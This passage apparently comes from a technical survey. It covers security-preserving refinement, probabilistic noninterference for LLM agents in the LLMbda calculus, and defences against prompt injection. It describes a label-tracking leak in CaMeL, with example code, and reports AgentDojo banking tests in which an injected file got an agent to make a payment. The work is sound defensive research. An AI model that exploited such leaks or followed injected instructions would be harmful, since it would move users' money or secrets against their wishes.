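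One way to avoid this problem is to state secrecy as a condition on single runs. Cock uses the condition that the visible value differs from the secret, meaning that an attacker has not guessed it. Under havoc y, the weakest precondition of y ≠ secret is false, so the proof fails at the start and exposes the problem. If the program instead chooses y by tossing a coin after fixing the secret, the least probability of y ≠ secret is 1/2. Every refinement must keep at least that probability, so y := secret, which reduces it to 0, is not a refinement. This works for choices that the program makes itself, but nobody can require a language model to choose its replies by a fair coin toss.

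### Recording what an observer could know

Morgan (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, changed the refinement relation instead. Alongside a visible variable v and a hidden variable h, the state gets a third variable, the shadow H. It contains every value that h could have, as far as an observer can tell from the program text and everything visible so far. If h starts as an unknown number from 0 to 3, the shadow develops as follows:

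| Program | Shadow afterwards |
|---|---|
| havoc v | {0, 1, 2, 3} |
| v := h mod 2 | {0, 2} or {1, 3} |
| v := h mod 2; v := 0 | {0, 2} or {1, 3} |
| v := h | only the actual value of h |

A refinement may still reduce the possible results for v and h, but it must not shrink the shadow, so v := h no longer refines havoc v.

In the third row, the observer remembers the first value of v although the program has overwritten it. Morgan shows that one cannot avoid this without giving up ordinary laws of refinement. Take a program that copies h into v, erases v, and then sets v to anything:

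```
(v := h; v := 0); havoc v   =   v := h; (v := 0; havoc v)
                            =   v := h; havoc v
                            ⊑   v := h; skip
                            =   v := h
```

Each step after the first either involves only v or removes a skip, and a developer should be able to make these steps without searching the program for secrets. The last program reveals h. Since refinement must not reveal anything new, the first program must already reveal h. A similar argument shows that the observer must be able to see which branch the program took. So h := 0 ⊓ h := 1 reveals h, while a single command that sets h to 0 or 1 does not.

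In this theory the demon cannot see h either, so havoc v represents a component without access to the secret. If a program puts the secret into a prompt, the programmer has to model the call as v := f(h) for an unknown function f, which may reveal all of h.

Others have repaired the problem differently. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) restricts the schedulers that resolve the open choices. *Hidden-Markov Program Algebra with iteration* (2011) measures how much a program leaks. It uses a refinement order that holds in every context, which is stricter than requiring the refined program to leave an observer at least as uncertain, measured by Shannon entropy. The entropy requirement can hold for two program fragments on their own and fail once the same code surrounds both. Developers have applied security-preserving refinement to real systems, such as the operating-system kernel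 seL4, and *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) extends it to programs that run in parallel.

### Noninterference when a model is random

Noninterference, a common definition of secrecy, requires that two runs produce the same public results if they start with the same public data and differ only in their secrets. The definition also covers trust, where it requires that untrusted inputs not influence trusted results. An agent needs this property to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in data the agent reads.

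Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, prove a theorem of this kind for the LLMbda calculus, the small agent language with the numbered oracle described earlier. Every value carries a label, which can mark it as secret, untrusted, both or neither. A result inherits the labels of everything that influenced it, including the conditions of the branches that led to it. A model's reply inherits the label of the conversation so far. A tool that sends money can then refuse any argument labelled "untrusted".

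Tracking labels correctly is hard. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks labels in Python code. A program of the following kind sends an email exactly when a secret balance is above a limit:

```
tmp := true; rich := true;
if balance > limit then tmp := false;
if tmp then rich := false;
if rich then send email
```

When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment to rich. CaMeL raises a variable's label only in a branch that runs, so rich still counts as public and CaMeL allows the email. LLMbda prevents the same kind of leak through conversations by stopping any run in which a secret condition would change a public one.

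The theorem has to be probabilistic because two runs with a random model can differ even with the same secrets. Comparing only the *possible* results would be too weak. If a secret raises the probability of a public "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9, both answers remain possible, but anyone who can repeat the run will soon learn the secret. For programs that always finish, the theorem therefore requires the public results to have the same distribution for every secret.

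Some programs don't always finish, and whether LLMbda stops a run can itself depend on a secret. The theorem tolerates this. It requires a single list of probabilities, with a total of at most 1, that is at least as large as both distributions for every public result:

| | Result a | Result b | Does not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First secret | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second secret | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
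| Common upper list | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

This pair is allowed because the two runs could become identical if they finished more often. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for one secret and 0.3 and 0.7 for the other are not allowed, because the upper list would add up to 1.4. The difference between the two distributions (half the sum of the gaps between their probabilities) cannot exceed the average probability of not finishing. In the table, both are 0.15.

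The proof constructs the upper list with a modified interpreter that returns a dummy value instead of running any computation whose label has become too secret. This interpreter produces each public result at least as often as the real one, and it behaves identically for both secrets because it never uses them.

The proof covers every program in the language, including agents that run code written by a model, and any distribution of replies that depends only on the current conversation. This restriction avoids the problem with havoc, which may return a secret that the model has never seen. It also means that the theorem does not cover a supplier whose model remembers a secret conversation and uses it in a later public one.

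Lean checks all the theorems, and the interpreter that runs the agents is a Lean function. One theorem states that if one draws all the replies at random and then runs the interpreter, the results have exactly the distribution that the noninterference theorem is about. The proof does not cover the code that contacts the model over the network or the choice of labels and checks for each tool, which a developer has to get right.

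### The banking test

An agent that could never act on untrusted data would be of little use, so the language has a command, endorse, that marks an untrusted value as trusted. For example, an agent might map a model's classification of an email to one of a few fixed tags and then endorse the result. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing a value cannot weaken the protection of secrets, though it does weaken the protection against untrusted data.

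Randori is an agent tested on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. It prompts a model to write a program that carries out the user's request, tries the program on artificial data, and only then runs it on the real account. The model selects what to endorse before it receives any untrusted data.

The test paired each of 16 tasks with each of 9 attacks and ran every pair three times with each of three models, for 1,296 runs in total. The attack succeeded in two runs. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed an action that a program for the user's task would never contain, so writing the program in advance was usually enough to stop it. Both successes were among the 423 runs of the 47 harder pairs.

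Without attacks, the agents completed the following numbers of tasks in 48 runs:

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 | 31 |
| CaMeL, security policies off | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL, security policies on | 18 | 18 |

With only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, so the first two rows are hard to tell apart. The gap to the last row is larger, but part of it comes from looser rules, since Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and may endorse data.

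Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorse, the attack fails, but so does the task when the file has not been tampered with, because the agent can never make a payment based on a file's contents.
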